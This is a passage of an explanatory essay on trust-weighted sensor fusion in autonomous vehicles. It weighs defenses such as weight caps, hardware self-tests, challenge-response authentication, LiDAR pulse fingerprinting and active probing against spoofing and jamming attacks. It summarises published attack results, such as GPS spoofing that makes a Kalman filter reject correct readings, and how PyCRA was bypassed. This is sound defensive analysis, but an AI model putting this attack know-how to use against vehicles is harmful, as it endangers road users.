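When Shen and colleagues gave a patient attacker two minutes, though, the right attack settings took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. They attacked a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by its uncertainty and usually rejects readings too far from the current estimate. Once the false GPS signal has pulled the estimate far enough, correct readings from the other sensors look like outliers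 and the filter rejects them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

A learned gate may behave differently, but any defense that compares new readings with an estimate built from old ones could have this weakness. That includes another suggestion from Zhou and colleagues, to predict the scene from earlier frames and distrust whichever sensor departs from the prediction.

A limit strict enough to hold off the attacker for two minutes would allow a change of only about 0.0004 at a time, so the gate would need nearly two minutes to stop using a dead camera. Even with a limit of 0.02, this takes 2 seconds, during which a car moving at 15 meters per second travels 30 meters.

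In *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (2026), a moving average of trust smooths out brief disturbances, but it is slow to catch up with the current value when a source recovers.

The designer could let each weight fall immediately but rise only slowly, and give any unassigned weight to a dummy stream that always outputs 0.5. If the camera in the pedestrian example fails, its 0.4 goes to the dummy stream, the fused probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the car brakes. But an attacker could use the same rule to remove the influence of the unaltered sensors. If an altered camera image makes the gate cut the LiDAR and radar weights to zero, their combined 0.6 goes to the dummy stream immediately, and the fused probability falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

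### Lifting the cap on evidence that is hard to forge

The designer could instead keep a tight cap in normal use and lift it only on proof that a sensor has failed. The proof has to come from something the attacker can't influence, such as a hardware self-test. Texas Instruments' *IWR1843* (2019), the datasheet for a radar chip, lists several suitable checks. The chip measures its transmitter's output power, compares its frequency sweep with the ideal one, and feeds the transmitter's signal directly into the receiver. If the last test fails, the gate can drop the radar and divide its weight among the other sensors, even if their weights then exceed the cap.

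An attacker at the roadside would find it hard to make that test fail, because the test signal stays inside the device. But the same datasheet lists a check for receiver saturation, which strong outside interference can trigger. If the designer lifts the cap when that check detects saturation, an attacker can remove the cap by jamming the radar.

The main objection is that a self-test misses many of the conditions in which a gate should shift its weights. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Fog, rain and glare are environmental, and they don't count as faults under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctioning electronics. A camera in thick fog and a radar knocked out of alignment by a minor collision can both pass every test of their circuits, so the cap would stay in place.

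An attacker could also cause a real failure. If they smashed a camera, they would pass this check because the camera had really failed, and this would lift the cap on any other sensor they control.

Passing a self-test doesn't show that the incoming signal is genuine, so researchers have tried to authenticate the signal. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe a method called PyCRA for sensors that send out a signal and measure what returns. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, and anything it still receives must come from somewhere else. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, completely bypassed PyCRA on a medical drop counter, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

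LiDAR has a similar history. Some commercial LiDARs randomly vary the interval between their laser pulses and accept only echoes with the right interval, but attackers can flood the receiver with so many pulses that some pairs match. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check by also varying the relative strength of the two pulses in each pair. In a test attack on a prototype aimed at a pedestrian 40 meters away, 73% of the measurements were correct with the new check and none were without it.

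The researchers ran this test indoors and applied the check afterwards to recorded data. The test covered one kind of attack, and they note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a further defense. For now, this evidence better supports tightening a cap than lifting one, because accepting a false signal with the cap lifted gives the attacker control of the output, while rejecting a genuine signal loses some accuracy.

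A vehicle can also test its sensors by moving. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add small deliberate disturbances to a drone's controls and check whether the readings from suspect sensors change as they should. In simulation, this exposed false satellite-navigation and LiDAR data. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) compares versions of a detector with and without such probing. The version with probing had fewer failures, especially when several sensors were under attack, while the version without it kept treating a sensor as compromised after the attack had ended.

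Probing could therefore help a gate restore a sensor's weight sooner. But Tian and colleagues' method needs some already secure sensors, and an attacker who tracks the vehicle closely might be able to add the expected response to the false readings.
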